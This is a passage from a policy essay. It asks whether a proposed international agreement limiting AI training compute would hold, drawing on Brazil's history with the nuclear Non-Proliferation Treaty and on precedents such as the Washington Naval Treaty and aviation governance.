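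The Council could let a favoured ally train a model above the limit. MIRI's draft allows such exemptions for activities that the agreement's director-general considers safe, unless a Council member objects. The excluded country would have no vote, though Brazil's silence over India's exemption suggests it might not have objected even with one.

Leaving would cost the country its chips, so it stays and asks for the same exemption. From then on it mentions the ally whenever inspectors want something. If the insult doubles what the government would pay to avoid unequal treatment, the risk needed to make it accept the inspections rises to

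(0.1 + 0.54) / 3 ≈ 21 per cent.

The exception therefore weakens inspection long before it causes a country to withdraw. The Council might not notice, because the country would still be a member and keeping its main promise.

A vote at the beginning might have been a small concession that reduced this resentment, but a half-measure might not have worked. In 2005 Brazil rejected the idea of longer, renewable Security Council seats because it wanted permanent ones. Mukherjee told E-International Relations, an online publication, that rising powers typically want to join the group that manages the international order and to be its members' equals. A country with a seat but no vote can attend meetings, but it will be reminded at each one that it is not an equal.

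### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Brazil gave up a partly built nuclear weapons option but kept its enrichment plants. Most countries outside frontier AI have no comparable programme, so they have less to bargain with and fewer domestic institutions to resist inspectors. They also can't claim that they gave something up and got nothing for it, so any grievance would have to rest on unequal rules alone. The predictions about inspection and permitted projects apply better to countries with their own AI developers, such as France and South Korea, than to Brazil today.

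A larger difference between AI and nuclear weapons is AI's economic uses. Brazil could give up the bomb without making any of its companies less competitive, but a country without the best AI could fall behind in software, medicine, finance and much else, and the gap might widen every year. In the imaginary case above, the excluded country's companies could lose business because of the ally's better model. The country would then complain about money as well as rank, so anyone judging by Brazil's patience with the NPT may underestimate how strongly other countries would react.

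Aaron Scher answered this objection in a talk about MIRI's draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. He agreed that the market for AI is much larger than in earlier cases, but replied that superintelligence is self-destructive in a way that nuclear weapons are not. A bomb gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner too. If that is right, an excluded country loses nothing by not having one. But the reply works only on governments that believe it. The agreement would also ban useful models that fall between today's systems and a dangerous superintelligence, and the reply doesn't cover those.

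Companies control much of the access to frontier AI. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. Excluded governments may complain less than Brazil did, because they can buy from a company that would never have a reason to rank them. They also have leverage that Brazil lacked in nuclear affairs, because they can tax, regulate or exclude companies that want their customers. The June episode shows the limit of both, since a company's willingness to sell matters little once its own government forbids the sale.

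AI also moves faster than treaties. The model Additional Protocol came 29 years after the NPT opened for signature, so Brazil had a generation to adjust between one demand and the next. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall after three years to

16 / 3³ ≈ 0.6 of a chip

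to prevent the same things. This is why their draft restricts AI research as well as computing. If the restriction leaked, the Council would have to tighten inspections almost every year, and the quarrel that Brazil has had once over the Protocol would become routine.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. They think non-proliferation might work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons, and that the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. They also found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They suggest reconsidering an idea from the early nuclear age, an international monopoly in which a single body would control the technology, but they think it is too early to say which approach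 is most feasible.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI, like nuclear technology, can strengthen a nation and cause mass destruction, and that governments can control scarce advanced chips much as they control uranium. The comparison is fair for counting chips but weaker for judging how they are used. Weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, whereas the same chips can be used for a hospital's work and to train a prohibited model. Inspectors would have to know what each cluster was being used for, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require continuous physical access at first. Such access would be much more intrusive than the inspections Brazil resisted at Resende.

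An article in Lawfare still presents the IAEA as a possible model for verification. A contributor to UN Today thinks verification is close to impossible and a comprehensive treaty is unrealistic. The contributor prefers a coalition of major powers that would agree on thresholds, testing standards and incident reports, as countries did in the early years of aviation. The comparison with aviation is encouraging for excluded states because every member of the International Civil Aviation Organization votes for its governing council, and Brazil regularly wins one of the seats for countries of chief importance in air transport. Brazil earned that rank through the size of its industry, and Mukherjee would call an institution that allows this open. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for countries that host a certain share of monitored chips.

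An international monopoly would not necessarily satisfy a country like Brazil either. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership. Álvaro Alberto, who represented Brazil in the talks, objected to Brazil giving up control of its minerals without specific compensation.

Finally, Brazil is one country, and its five episodes are not independent evidence. The same foreign ministry was involved in all of them and the same president in most. Even the safest prediction has weak support if it rests on Brazil alone. If a country had a 10 per cent chance of leaving the NPT each year, the probability that it would still be a member after 28 years would be

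0.9²⁸ ≈ 5 per cent.

Brazil's record therefore barely rules out a risk that high. The NPT's other members are much better evidence, since only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

Mukherjee's own cases are less reassuring. His book follows three rising powers: the United States as it dealt with the rules of war at sea in the mid-1800s, Japan under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, and India as the Cold War powers built the non-proliferation system. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for their limits on AI training. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States under that treaty, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. India supported non-proliferation in the 1950s and early 1960s, refused the NPT in 1968 and tested a nuclear device six years later. Unlike Brazil, both countries had powerful rivals and the means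 to compete with them. Excluded states with both are the most likely to break an AI agreement.
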